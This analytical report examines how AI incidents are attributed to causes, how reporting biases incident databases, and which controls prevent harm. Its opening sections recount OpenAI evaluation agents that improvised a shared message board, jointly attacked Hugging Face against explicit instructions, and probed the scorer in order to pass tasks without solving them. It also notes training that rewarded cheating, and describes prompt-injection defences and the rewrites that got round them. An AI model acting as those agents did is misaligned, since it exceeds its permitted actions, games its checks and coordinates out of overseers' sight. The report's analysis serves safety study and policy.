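Each ExploitGym task asks an agent to exploit a particular flaw in a program and retrieve a hidden string called a flag. Some tasks appear impossible to solve this way. Agents stuck on such tasks looked for ways to cheat, noticed traces of other agents in a shared software repository, and began leaving messages there. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 took part in the attack on Hugging Face. The attack had previously seemed to involve only one or two agents, according to the Washington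 Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026).

The agents' instructions do not explain the attack. Wijk and colleagues report that the agents were clearly told to use only the intended flaw and warned that they would fail if they did anything else. Agents often acknowledged in their written reasoning that attacking Hugging Face was out of bounds. One wrote: "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Of the 533 agents active on the message board while the attack was growing, more than 90 per cent joined in. The investigators describe one agent that refused to take part and found none that tried to alert a human.

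The accounts differ on what the agents were trying to do. In July, OpenAI said they were trying to obtain test solutions from Hugging Face's database, and its technical report also describes them as looking for solutions. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents were mainly trying to find out how the automatic scorer worked. The investigators used a language model to analyse the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. The model classified 97 as interested in the scorer and 89 as interested in solutions or records of other attempts. It classified the scorer as the main motive for about 60 per cent and solutions or records for about 30 per cent, but the investigators did not have time to check these classifications carefully.

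The agents had already worked out how to calculate the flags. They held back from submitting them because they expected the scorer to read their transcripts and disqualify them for cheating. OpenAI was not using such a scorer, so the calculated flags would have earned full marks. Both accounts describe an attempt to pass the test without doing the task, so the label is the same whichever motive is correct. The motive does affect the remedy, because keeping the solutions off Hugging Face would not have removed the agents' interest in the scorer.

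### What OpenAI found in its training records

OpenAI traced the cheating partly to rewards during training. In one task, an agent had to recreate a software library that it could only test from outside. It found a way to copy the hidden original and earned reward for the copy. In another, an agent had to give a social media post a particular update time, but the interface had no way to set one. The agent took control of the underlying system to change the time, and again earned reward. OpenAI found that this kind of cheating became more common over the training runs that contributed to the main model in the attack.

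This is good evidence of misspecification, because the reward favoured behaviour that OpenAI did not want. But OpenAI also offers an explanation that sounds like misgeneralization. It had trained its models to cooperate through an official communication tool, and it believes they extended this behaviour to improvised channels. It says the message board took the models outside their normal training conditions.

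Other details in the same account suggest that the conditions were more familiar than this implies. Agents had occasionally used improvised channels in training, and training had reinforced the habit. They had been leaving one another notes in the shared repository since May, and the main model had trained during that period. On 13 May, an agent in a training run used somebody else's exposed Hugging Face credential to look for a missing file. OpenAI does not establish that training rewarded every step, so generalization may explain how the separate habits combined into a large attack.

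Whether to label this incident misspecification or misgeneralization again depends on what counts as the specification. Under the prompt, an honest failure was better than an attack on another company, but in at least some tasks the training reward had been higher for cheating than for an honest failure. Misspecification seems the better label because OpenAI used the reward to build the model, but someone classifying the incident from the prompt alone would have reason to record misgeneralization.

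The evaluation's unsolved tasks made the problem worse. OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, or 22 per cent, and that these made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to appear there as one that some model had solved. Some of the 198 may be very hard rather than impossible, and agents with larger reasoning budgets were also more likely to join the board. Even so, removing the unsolved tasks would probably have prevented most of the messages.

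OpenAI also missed several warnings. An internal team noticed the message board and some forbidden internet access around 26 May. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, and staff traced the activity to an ExploitGym evaluation whose agents were using the repository as a message board. The on-call team advised that the run didn't need to be stopped. In early July the agents' activity knocked the repository offline. After finding that the agents had taken control of it, OpenAI rebuilt it and resumed its cyber evaluations on 7 July. Agents set up a new message board the next day.

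These decisions make deployment failure a cause as well. OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. In preliminary tests, the instructions and software that it uses in its products cut the models' tendency to attack infrastructure more than 100-fold. If those figures are right, OpenAI could have prevented much of the harm without retraining the model.

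The independent investigation can confirm only part of this explanation. It provides some of the evidence about what the agents did, but all the evidence about why training produced such agents comes from OpenAI. Wijk and colleagues worked at OpenAI for six days and could not run the main model. They relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse the transcripts, although about 5 per cent of the attacking agents were instances of that model, and they acknowledge that they might not have noticed if it had misled them. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their account, and it removed some context about how the main model was trained and used. Their remit did not cover how the behaviour arose in training, although The Decoder reported that METR had wanted independent investigators to examine this, including whether particular training runs had reinforced the misbehaviour.

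### A rebuild of the first step

Wang and colleagues tested whether agents given impossible tasks would start using a shared channel nobody had assigned to them. The researchers did not try to reproduce the attack itself.

The experiment used 70 agents, all running Claude Haiku 4.5, in separate environments on an offline network. Half could not finish their work because they lacked a decryption key, which, according to a note they were given, had gone to another agent by mistake. A line in the configuration listed a shared message board, and no rule prohibited its use. In the matched control, the same line listed a read-only copy of some files instead, although the board was still running.

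When the configuration listed the board, all 35 agents without a key read it, and 11 of them posted requests for their key, the first within 62 seconds. None of the 70 agents in the control posted anything. Those 70 include agents that had their keys, so the fair comparison is between all the agents in each group, 11 of 70 against none of 70. If the agents acted independently, a difference this large would occur by chance about three times in 10,000. But agents could read one another's posts, and one request may have encouraged the next, so the evidence is weaker than that probability alone would indicate.

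Across all the runs, none of the 233 agents that had their keys opened the board, which supports the idea that agents look for help because they can't finish a task. It also meant that no agent ever gave its key to another.

In other runs, Wang and colleagues explicitly told agents not to message other workers, but 39 of the 50 agents without a key still posted. This does not show that the rule increased posting, because those runs also contained a sentence about scoring that the original incident reports lack.

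The rebuild is much milder than the real incident. Asking a colleague for a missing key is reasonable when nobody has forbidden it, and the agents had a ready-made board, whereas OpenAI's agents had to improvise one. The result supports the claim that impossible tasks and a visible shared channel can start unplanned coordination, even in a model from another company. It cannot show why hundreds of agents then attacked somebody else's servers, or whether OpenAI's training rewards were to blame.

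### How the labels changed

| Incident | Label from early news | Label after later evidence | Main source for the cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uber crash | Misgeneralization | Misspecification and deployment failure | NTSB |
| GPT-4o's flattery | Unknown, or misgeneralization | Misspecification and deployment failure | OpenAI |
| Grok's antisemitic posts | Malicious use or misspecification | Misspecification and deployment failure, with malicious use in some exchanges | xAI |
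| Grok's sexualised images | Malicious use | Malicious use and misspecification | Public statements and product changes by X and xAI |
| Attack on Hugging Face | Malicious use | Misspecification and deployment failure, possibly with misgeneralization | OpenAI; partly Wijk and colleagues |

Misspecification is one of the later labels in all five cases, but a coder relying on early news would probably have chosen it in only one. Five famous incidents cannot establish how often this happens, but they suggest a reason to expect it. Outsiders can see a user's provocation or a system's strange behaviour long before they can see a reward signal or a braking rule. The pattern may also exaggerate how common misspecification is, because an investigator can quote a faulty rule, whereas showing that a model generalized badly usually requires retraining it under different conditions, which nobody did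 in any of these cases.

Developers also have an interest in which cause people accept. Blaming users moves responsibility outside the company, as Musk's first comments did in both Grok cases. Blaming an outdated instruction implies that the company has already fixed the problem and that customers can trust the model itself. OpenAI called the Hugging Face attack the result of a "rare and unexpected confluence of events", which makes a repeat sound unlikely, although related behaviour over the previous two months appears in its own records. OpenAI also asked the outside investigators to consider whether the benchmark had contributed, but the model's training was outside their remit.

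A developer's explanation can be true even when it serves the developer's interests. xAI's account fits the timing of Grok's posts, and the unsolved tasks clearly contributed to the Hugging Face attack. But a developer's statement deserves more weight when it damages the developer, as when OpenAI admitted that it had rewarded cheating and let a suspicious evaluation continue. People classifying incidents could make these explanations easier to judge by recording who supplied each one and whether anyone outside the company had checked it.

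## What gets reported and what the records omit

Even if coders labelled every record correctly, the share assigned to each cause would describe only recorded incidents, which are a small and uneven selection of the harm that AI systems do. An incident enters a database only if somebody notices the harm, connects it with an AI system and reports it. This is much more likely for some causes than for others.

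### Three quantities in one count

The number of recorded incidents with a given cause depends on how widely people use the systems, how often a use causes harm, and how often someone records the harm:

recorded incidents = exposure × harms per exposure × share of harms recorded

Exposure is the number of uses, users or deployments in which the harm could have occurred. The invented figures below show how a cause with more reports can have a lower rate of harm.

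| | Malicious use: fraud with a video generator | Misgeneralization: coding agent deletes the wrong data |
|---|---|---|
| Uses in a year | 1 billion | 10 million |
| Harms per million uses | 1 | 20 |
| Harms | 1,000 | 200 |
| Share recorded | 10% | 5% |
| Recorded incidents | 100 | 10 |

Malicious use accounts for 91 per cent of the records and 83 per cent of the harms, but a use of the coding agent is 20 times as likely to cause harm. The number of records can also rise while the agent becomes safer. If people used the agent four times as much and each use became half as dangerous, the number of records would double.

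*A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* lists six conditions for an incident to be recorded in a database: the harm must be detectable, someone must recognise it as an AI failure, a record of it must survive, someone must report it, the database must pick up the report, and the event must fit the database's definition. The pass rates multiply, so if 80 per cent of cases pass each step, about 26 per cent end up in the database, but if half pass each step, fewer than 2 per cent do.

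Reporting rates do differ this much in other fields. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) cites an estimate that 91 per cent of wildlife collisions with commercial aircraft reach the US aviation authority's reporting systems. Surveys from 2005 to 2017 suggest that about 4.8 per cent of victims of mass-market consumer fraud complain to a government body or a Better Business Bureau, a US consumer organisation. Nobody has comparable figures for the three causes of AI incidents.

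### Estimating harm and exposure separately

The method in *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* comes from epidemiology, where researchers also have to study harm in populations that they can observe only in part. An analyst begins with a *monitoring question*, which has four components:

- Subject: who or what is at risk.
- Opportunity: what exposes the subject to the harm.
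- Risk event: the harm to count.
- Timeframe: the period in which to count it.

The analyst then estimates harm and exposure separately for two periods. The best evidence is a direct measurement, such as compulsory crash reports. Without one, the analyst combines partial sources, and if those are also missing, asks experts for a plausible range. If that range spans more than a factor of 100, or the experts cannot agree, the analyst gives no estimate. Incident databases provide only a minimum estimate of harm.

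When exposure is growing, a trend is "escalating" if harm grows faster than exposure and "mitigating" if it grows more slowly, so total harm can still rise in a mitigating trend. When exposure is shrinking, a trend is "concentrating" if harm doesn't fall as fast as exposure and "receding" if it falls faster.

The researchers tested the method on conversations in which US users sought support from chatbots about suicidal thoughts or self-harm. They asked in how many of these conversations each year the chatbot encouraged such thoughts or acts, or failed to discourage them. "Harm" here means an inadequate reply, whether or not the user was injured.

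A language model searched the AIID and found 2 matching incidents in 2024 and 12 in 2025. The model had agreed with people on full matches about as well as they agreed with one another. Both 2024 records concern one person's suicide. Of the 2025 records, six concern individuals, three report safety tests and three describe a wider pattern, such as OpenAI's statement about how many of its users show signs of suicidal thoughts. The model estimated that the records represent 2 cases of harm in 2024 and between 10,014 and 110,025 in 2025. Two of the pattern reports account for nearly all of that increase.

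The number of records rose sixfold while the harm they represent rose at least 5,000-fold, and neither figure measures the real trend. The search software is designed to report no trend when either period has fewer than three full matches, as 2024 does. The OECD's monitor was no better a guide to the trend. It had 8 matches in 2024 and 77 in 2025, but after the researchers removed duplicates and pattern reports, only 1 individual case remained from 2024 and 3 from 2025.

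For a better estimate, the researchers used figures from OpenAI, which had reported that about 0.15 per cent of its weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. OpenAI had also reported how often its models replied badly in challenging conversations of this kind. The researchers combined these figures with estimates of the number of US users and assumed that other companies' chatbots behaved similarly.

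| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Matching AIID records | 2 | 12 |
| Relevant conversations (exposure) | 4 million | 12 million |
| Inadequate replies (harm) | 2.4 million | 4 million |
| Inadequate replies per 100 conversations | 60 | 33 |

Total harm rose by about two thirds while the rate fell by almost half. The researchers classify the trend as "mitigating", with a weight of 59 per cent, against 32 per cent for "unclassifiable" and 10 per cent for "escalating".

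The fall in the rate comes almost entirely from OpenAI's scores for its own newer models. An error in the number of users would change both totals but barely affect the rate. The rate would be wrong, however, if other companies' chatbots had not improved as much. The case is convincing evidence against relying on the record count, but weaker evidence that chatbots in general became safer. It also doesn't show why a chatbot replies badly. Training may have rewarded agreeing with users, which is misspecification, or good behaviour learned in short conversations may break down in long ones, which could be misgeneralization.

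Data on self-driving cars are better because US companies must report certain crashes. The researchers counted 537 reported incidents involving injury or property damage in 2024 and 1,021 in 2025, while estimated mileage grew from 57 million to 187 million miles. The rate fell from about nine incidents per million miles to between five and six. The 2025 mileage is partly an extrapolation, but the rate still fell unless that estimate is far too high.

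The method works worst for malicious use, the largest category in the AIID's recent records. To estimate a rate per attempt for investment scams that use deepfakes, the researchers would need the number of attempts, but criminals do not publish it and failed attempts mostly go unreported. They gave no estimate for these scams or for AI-enabled cyberattacks on large financial companies.

### What each channel favours

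News coverage favours vivid fraud and deepfakes. A fake video of a film star selling investments, for example, has a famous face, a victim and an obvious wrongdoer, and needs no technical explanation. *From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025), a study of 962 AIID incidents, points out that the media prefer surprising or controversial events, that contributors submit only a small fraction of the coverage, and that nearly all their submissions are in English.

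Richards and colleagues found that neither the developer nor the deployer is known in 9.4 per cent of the incidents, and that 80 per cent of those involve deepfakes. This matters for sorting by cause because a journalist can tell that somebody forged a video without knowing which program made it, but would have to know the program to identify a faulty objective.

Some harms will probably never reach an incident database. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* gives the example of a credit-scoring model that penalises people in certain postcodes of a country where few people speak English. No single victim can afford to pursue the case, and no journalist hears of it. The cause could easily be a faulty specification, so collections built from news reports probably undercount faulty specifications more than malicious use.

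Still, news coverage also misses most fraud. The AIID lists 21 incidents of deepfake investment scams in the United States for 2025, whereas the FBI received about 4,400 complaints of investment fraud that mentioned AI. The two figures are not strictly comparable, since one incident can have thousands of victims and some complaints may involve other uses of AI. Contributors' interests also affect the record. Richards and colleagues found seven incidents about police use of ShotSpotter, a system that locates gunfire by sound, and suspect that the number partly reflects what a small team of editors chose to submit.

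Security disclosures are skewed towards attacks because security researchers look for weaknesses that an attacker could exploit. These disclosures seldom establish that anyone was harmed, as those in *The Agent Incident Registry* show. According to *Position* (2024), a proposal for reporting AI security incidents, the weaknesses of AI models are often well known, but their exploitation in practice is not.

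Companies' own reports over-represent the problems the companies monitor. Anthropic's safeguards team gave Verizon, which publishes an annual study of data breaches, information on 793 actors who had broken Anthropic's usage policies in the year to February 2026. A dataset of policy violations will consist mostly of misuse, no matter how often the same models fail honest users. Automatic monitoring also has gaps. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than monitors, reported 38.3 per cent of incidents.

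Companies also choose which incidents to pass on. In Verizon's latest figures for large financial companies, about 96 per cent of the recorded security incidents were confirmed data breaches. The true share is probably lower, because large banks likely deal with other incidents internally and call in outside investigators only when they have lost data.

A catalogue's scope can determine which causes appear in it. *AI Hacking Incidents* (2026) lists 289 cyberattacks from January 2023 to 17 November 2026 in which attackers reportedly used AI, so almost every entry is malicious use by definition. METR's list of 44 agent incidents instead covers agents that acted clearly against their users' intentions. Pooling the two lists would make about 87 per cent of incidents malicious, but that figure reflects only the lengths of the lists.

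The hacking catalogue is more useful for questions within its scope. It grades the evidence that attackers used AI as confirmed in 146 cases, strong in 110 and suspected in 33. The number of recorded attacks rose from 27 in 2024 to 80 in 2025 and 177 in the first ten and a half months of 2026. These are counts of published reports, and 201 of the 289 cases each rest on a single independent publisher. Attacks very probably increased, but security firms were also looking harder for signs of AI.

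### The evidence needed to identify a cause

*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* lists the information investigators need after an incident. Much of it corresponds to the questions that distinguish the three causes from one another and from deployment failure.

| Evidence | What it helps to establish |
|---|---|
| The user's prompts and earlier activity | Whether somebody intended the harm |
| System instructions and the assigned task | Whether anyone asked for or allowed the behaviour |
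| Training objective, including guidance to human raters | Whether training favoured the behaviour |
| Range of situations in training and testing | Whether the conditions were unfamiliar |
| Logs of inputs, reasoning and actions | What the system faced and what it did |
| Records of changes to the model and its software | Whether a recent update introduced the fault |
| Permissions and supervision | Whether the deployment was at fault |

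Public records rarely contain the details needed to identify an incident's cause. According to *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, the data in the AI Incident Database (AIID) and the OECD's monitor lack activity logs, system details and information about the agent's tools. An article may quote a user's prompt, or a company may publish its chatbot's instructions, as xAI did with Grok. Training objectives and test coverage hardly ever become public unless the developer explains the failure.

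Developers seldom supply the details missing from incident reports. The AI Incident Database (AIID) began tagging official responses in 2023 in the hope that companies would provide them. By March 2025 editors had tagged 163 reports as responses, but Richards and colleagues judged that 97 per cent did not meet the database's definition. Many recorded the reactions of victims, campaigners or politicians. Only five were official statements volunteered by a developer or deployer, and even these contained almost nothing about what the company had learned or would change.

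Security advisories can be just as uninformative about causes. For the email attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot, the public advisories described what happened but not why the hidden instruction worked. Copilot may have failed to distinguish the hidden instruction from a genuine request, or it may have distinguished them and followed the instruction anyway. Investigators would need the model's reasoning, the logs and the history of Microsoft's defences to determine which happened. A coder can record malicious use if somebody carries out such an attack, but cannot say whether a faulty specification or poor generalization let it succeed.

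Some evidence disappears before anyone asks for it. In 2025 Anthropic kept users' inputs and the model's outputs for 30 days by default, but for up to two years if it detected a violation of its usage policies. Limiting storage protects users' privacy, but under this rule evidence of detected misuse lasts longer than evidence of ordinary failures. Some business customers have agreements under which the developer stores nothing.

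Even developers may not know what caused an incident. Paeth and colleagues note that customers can adapt a system in ways its developer does not see, and that logs may record too little or be destroyed or corrupted. They conclude that mandatory reporting will still leave gaps.

If researchers drop the incidents whose cause is unknown, they distort the share attributed to each cause. Suppose 40 of 100 incidents are malicious and 60 are not, and coders can identify the cause in 90 per cent of the malicious incidents but only 20 per cent of the others. They will identify 36 malicious incidents and 12 others, so malicious use will appear to cause 75 per cent of incidents instead of 40. Researchers could at least alert readers to the problem by reporting the 52 unknown cases too.

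### What the new reporting laws will add

Governments can compel developers to provide evidence that journalists cannot obtain. The European Union, California and New York have passed laws that require reports of AI incidents, but the laws cover only severe ones and mostly keep the reports from the public.

| | EU AI Act | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Systems covered | High-risk systems and general-purpose models with systemic risk | Frontier models | Frontier models |
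| Events covered | "Serious incidents", mainly harm that has occurred | "Critical safety incidents", including some deception by models before any harm | Same definition as California |
| Usual deadline | 2, 10 or 15 days for high-risk systems, depending on the harm | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger to life | 72 hours |
| Public access to individual reports | No duty to publish | Exempt from the public records law | Confidential |
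| Regular summary | None required | Anonymised, annually from 2027 | Anonymised, annually from 2028 |

The EU's definition of a serious incident covers death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of obligations that protect fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment. Reports go to national authorities or, for general-purpose models, to the EU's AI Office. According to *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring*, no authority is required to combine these reports or share them with the public.

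The EU comes closest to asking for causes. The third draft of its code of practice for general-purpose models called for companies to report the chain of events behind a serious incident and include a "root cause analysis". But when *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* appeared in August 2025, the EU had not explained how companies should carry out this analysis or what evidence they should use. A company could report only that a user bypassed its safeguards, without examining why they failed.

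California's law applies to developers of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems. Sidhu and colleagues set out its four kinds of critical safety incident:

- Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, changes them or steals them, and this results in death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- The developer loses control of a model, which causes death or injury.
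- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk.

These categories give a little information about cause. The first will usually involve a malicious outsider, while the last two concern the model's behaviour, but neither distinguishes a faulty objective from unexpected generalization. The threshold also excludes most of the incidents that researchers have been sorting. Grok's antisemitic posts and the Replit deletion, for example, involved no deaths, injuries or catastrophic risk.

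The public will not see the individual reports, because the legal text reproduced by Counsel Stack exempts them from California's public records law. The state's Office of Emergency Services must instead publish anonymised, aggregated information each year. The first summary is due on 1 January 2027, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*. Because so few developers are covered, technical details that would reveal an incident's cause could also identify the company, so the office may have to leave them out.

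New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on the same day. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version in March 2026, and *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) describes the 72-hour deadline as a marked departure from California's law. According to IRMI, a publisher on risk and insurance, a report must give the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a short and plain description, and whether the incident involved internal use of a model. That list does not include the cause, and members of the public, who can also submit reports, will rarely know it.

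A short deadline makes sense for an emergency but leaves little time to find causes. The investigation of Uber's fatal crash took 20 months, and OpenAI needed weeks to explain the attack on Hugging Face, so a report filed within three days will often contain the developer's first guess at the cause.

Wei and Heim also write that one reporting system rarely succeeds both at helping an industry learn from failures and at holding companies responsible for them, because people who fear punishment disclose less. The fear of punishment gives developers another reason to blame users rather than their own training. US aviation partly avoids the problem with at least eight separate voluntary reporting programmes for different groups of employees, and AI has no equivalent on that scale.

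New York can fine a developer up to $1 million for a first violation, such as a missed report or a false statement, and up to $3 million for later ones. A brief, accurate description that omits the cause would apparently satisfy the law. But the state's new AI office can also require follow-up reports after an incident, according to PolicyRisk's summary of the act. It could ask for the system's instructions, its training objective and the conditions in which the developer tested it.

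## What the counts imply for safety effort

A government, company or research funder with limited money for reducing harm from AI might look at the incident databases, see that fraud comes first, and spend the money on fraud. Whether this is sensible depends on more than the count. The value of a project is roughly

benefit per unit of cost = (exposure × harm rate × severity × share preventable) / cost

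Exposure times the harm rate gives the number of harms. Severity is the average damage per harm, and the share preventable is the fraction of that damage the project would stop. At best, incident counts estimate only the number of harms, and reporting bias distorts even that estimate.

People who agree on this formula can still disagree about where effort should go. Some would allocate it according to observed harm, because that is the part anyone can check. Others would choose the controls that prevent the most harm, however coders classify its cause. Still others would prepare for the worst plausible harm, which past counts do not measure.

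### A worked example

Suppose, as in the earlier invented example, that there are 1,000 frauds a year with a video generator and 200 deletions by a coding agent. A funder has $1 million to spend on one of the two problems.

| Assumptions | Fraud losses prevented | Deletion losses prevented |
|---|---|---|
| Each harm costs $20,000, and the money prevents 30% of either | $6 million | $1.2 million |
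| As above, but each deletion costs $150,000 | $6 million | $9 million |
| Each harm costs $20,000, but the money prevents 10% of frauds or 80% of deletions | $2 million | $3.2 million |
| Each deletion costs $150,000, and the money prevents 10% of frauds or 80% of deletions | $2 million | $24 million |

The number of harms is the same in every row, but fraud is the first priority for funding only in the top row. If a few very large frauds raised the average loss to $300,000, fraud would lead with $30 million even under the bottom row's other assumptions.

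Frauds are five times as common as deletions, so deletions should take priority only if their greater severity and preventability together outweigh that factor of five. If under-reporting leaves only 100 of the frauds and 10 of the deletions in the databases, fraud looks ten times as common and the threshold appears to be ten. Someone working from the records would then wrongly choose fraud in the second row.

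The share of incidents that further spending could prevent also shrinks as spending grows. Giving every development team its own copy of a database is cheap and might stop most deletions, but the next million dollars would have to go toward preventing rarer mistakes.

### Following observed harm

The best argument for directing safety effort at observed harm is that its victims already exist. Deepfake scams are known to take people's savings, without relying on a disputed forecast, and a funder can check later whether the losses have fallen. On this view, effort should go to fraud, deepfakes and deployment failures, because malicious use is the largest category in the AIID's recent records and deployment failures are the largest in the sample of incidents involving children.

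There is some evidence that people who build and study AI pay too little attention to fraud. *The AI Model Risk Catalog* (Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues, 2025) examined model cards, the documents in which developers describe a model and its limits, on the Hugging Face site. Of 461,181 cards, 64,116 had a section on risks, but about 85 per cent of those sections contained nothing of substance, and most of these repeated the template's request for details. The remaining 15 per cent or so yielded 2,863 distinct risks, which the researchers compared with 967 risks from academic and industry frameworks and with 869 incidents in the AIID.

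Developers mostly described technical problems, such as a model's limitations, safety issues and bias. These problems account for over half of the harms in the incidents. Researchers gave more attention to governance, effects on society and threats to human agency, which together account for less than 15 per cent of the harms. The largest share of incidents involved malicious use and misinformation, but both groups under-represented them. Rao and colleagues suggest that these harms are hard to anticipate because they depend on unpredictable human behaviour.

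The mismatch is weaker evidence of neglect than it seems. A list of risks doesn't show how much effort goes into each one, and a developer who publishes an open model can do little about fraud once other people have downloaded it. Researchers also name some risks because they have not happened yet, so their list should differ from a record of past incidents. The labels are also uncertain, because GPT-4o sorted the incidents. When the researchers tested it on risks that people had already classified, it gave the same label 83 per cent of the time. Most of the disagreements involved malicious use, misinformation and system failures, the categories that matter for this comparison.

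*Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* turns its counts of incidents involving children into advice for policymakers. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* gives a basis for each of its five priorities:

| Priority | Stated basis |
|---|---|
| Switch off high-risk features for minors by default, such as intimate roleplay and voice cloning | 146 incidents of overreliance or misleadingly humanlike design, and 398 violations of contextual norms |
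| Verify consent before a system depicts a real person, and block sexual images of children | 447 incidents of sexualisation or sexual exploitation |
| Assess systems in schools, youth transport and similar settings for risks to children before deployment | 298 incidents that harmed public safety, with violation of contextual norms the most common failure (85) |
| Divide duties between developers and deployers | Literature on governance, not the counts |
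| Require companies to disclose incidents involving children | Every incident came from a voluntary collection |

Only the top three priorities are based on how often something happened, and all three depend partly on failure labels that the researchers consider provisional. The ranking of harms also needs care, because they warn that sexualisation may come first because it is visible and alarming, whereas emotional dependency builds up in private and rarely produces an event that anyone would report.

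The reasoning behind the second priority also has a gap, because one control may apply to incidents that coders labeled differently. The study concludes that controls on misuse alone would miss most of the sexual incidents, since coders attributed only a minority of them to malicious use. But a block on sexual images of identifiable children works the same way whether a coder would have called the incident malicious use or a violation of norms.

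### A precedent from road safety

Road safety offers a well-known example of people setting priorities by each cause's share of the total. Between 2005 and 2007, the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) sent researchers to crash scenes while the police were still there. NHTSA's *Critical Reasons for Crashes Investigated* (2018) gives results for 5,470 crashes, weighted to represent about 2.2 million nationwide. The researchers assigned the "critical reason" to the driver in 94 per cent of crashes, the vehicle in 2 per cent and the environment in 2 per cent, and it was unknown in the remaining 2 per cent.

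The critical reason is the immediate reason for the event that led to the first impact, often the last failure in a chain. The researchers normally recorded only one per crash. NHTSA warns several times that the critical reason is "not intended to be interpreted as the cause of the crash". According to the fact sheet, the researchers mostly looked at the vehicles from outside and did not inspect them in detail, so they could notice bad tyres but might miss an internal fault.

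Many people who repeated the figure ignored the warning. The headline of Adirondack Daily Enterprise's *Survey* (2019) put drivers "at fault" in 94 per cent of crashes, although the column explains what a critical reason is. Streetsblog USA's *The 94% Solution* (2020) complained that the US Transportation Secretary and various organisations still gave human error as the cause. Even before the 94 per cent figure, officials had said that human error was the critical reason for 93 per cent of crashes, but Stanford CIS (2013), a research centre on law and technology, could not find that number in the survey's report.

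People also used the figure to argue about what to do. According to Nelson Law's *Statistically Significant*, an article on the benefits of driver-assistance technology cited it, and in the debate that followed, one person called the figure propaganda and another thought it too low. A Maine resident attached the fact sheet to his testimony for the state legislature, in which he misquoted the figure as 96 per cent. He argued that vehicle inspections wasted resources, since only 2 per cent of Maine's road deaths would be due to the vehicle's condition.

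Neither argument follows from the share alone. When a driver makes the last mistake before a crash, the best remedy may be training, a safer road or a car that brakes by itself, and the survey did not compare these remedies. Investigators named the operator's inattention as the probable cause of Uber's fatal test-car crash, but in Volvo's simulations the car's factory braking system usually avoided the collision.

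A low share of crashes attributed to vehicles is also no evidence that a state can safely stop inspecting them, because inspections may keep that share low by taking dangerous vehicles off the road. Similarly, the MIT tracker put only 0.6 per cent of its AIID incidents under cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm, but developers already train models to refuse dangerous requests and restrict access to some capabilities. The count shows how much harm remained with those safeguards in place, and it could rise if developers dropped them.

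### Choosing controls by what they prevent

A funder can avoid some of these problems by ignoring the cause label and asking how much harm a control prevents. Wang and colleagues provide some of the evidence for AI agents by testing defences on the incidents they rebuilt.

Defences against prompt injection look for planted instructions, so they have nothing to detect in the 62 of 72 real-world incidents that had no attacker. In the rebuilds, all five main models caused more harm when there was no attacker than when they encountered untrusted instructions. Claude Sonnet 4.6 caused no harm in 138 sessions with untrusted instructions, but did in 26 per cent of sessions without an attacker. In the catalogue, incidents without an attacker also rose faster, from 13 in 2025 to 77 in the first ten months of 2026, while those with an attacker rose from 50 to 59.

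The low rate of harm from prompt injection does not make work on it unnecessary. In a rerun of eight published exploits, five still worked on GPT-4.1-mini, an older model, while between none and four worked on each newer model. The newer models may resist injected text because developers have already worked on the problem, in which case that work explains the low harm rate.

Other defences work with or without an attacker. The table pools the five models' results. In some tests, the researchers also rewrote the incident to get round the defence.

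| Defence | Harmful sessions | Harmful sessions after rewriting |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions or labels that tell the model what to trust | 26 of 198 (13%) | 6 of 15 (40%) |
| Checks on tools, such as lists of permitted actions and spending caps | 26 of 730 (4%) | 98 of 352 (28%) |
| Confirmation by a simulated user | 0 of 135 | Not tested |
| Tracking where data came from | 0 of 141 | 3 of 62 (5%) |

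The researchers tried different defences on different incidents, so the rows don't compare the defences fairly. Confirmation probably worked better here than it would in practice, because the simulated user approved only actions that the task had asked for. A person who sees dozens of such requests a day may start approving them by habit, much as Uber's operator stopped watching the road.

Requiring confirmation may also stop useful work. GPT-5.6-luna finished 7 of 27 tasks (26 per cent) with confirmation and 94 of 234 (40 per cent) without any defence. With only 27 sessions, the difference could be due to chance, but any lost work should count against the control. Most tasks could still finish when the defence was to track data.

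The tool checks failed mostly when they matched the form of an action and the rewritten version changed only that form. A better check looks at something an attacker cannot easily disguise. In one rebuild, a tool's description changed after the user had approved it. Harm occurred in 15 of 16 sessions when the approval was tied to the tool's name, and in none of 16 when the software compared a digital fingerprint of the description at each use.

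Warnings can reduce harm without requiring anyone's approval. In the rebuilds, the warnings that worked best named both a hazard and its consequence. Warnings that named only the hazard left harm at 58 to 82 per cent, compared with 85 to 98 per cent without any warning. Providing a safe way to do the task helped little unless the task mentioned it, in which case harm fell to between 17 and 60 per cent.

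People can only warn about hazards they know of. Wang and colleagues knew of these hazards because they had rebuilt the incidents, so such warnings are better suited to preventing repeat incidents than unforeseen ones.

Limits on what an agent can do don't require such foresight. The researchers recommend keeping the passwords for live systems in an account the agent cannot use, and requiring a person to approve destructive commands and payments. Whatever cause the coders assigned, such limits could reduce the damage in the 44 of 72 real-world incidents (61 per cent) in which the agent acted on the wrong target or with unchecked authority. The main advantage of choosing controls by what they prevent is that a company can act before anyone has agreed on how to classify the incidents.

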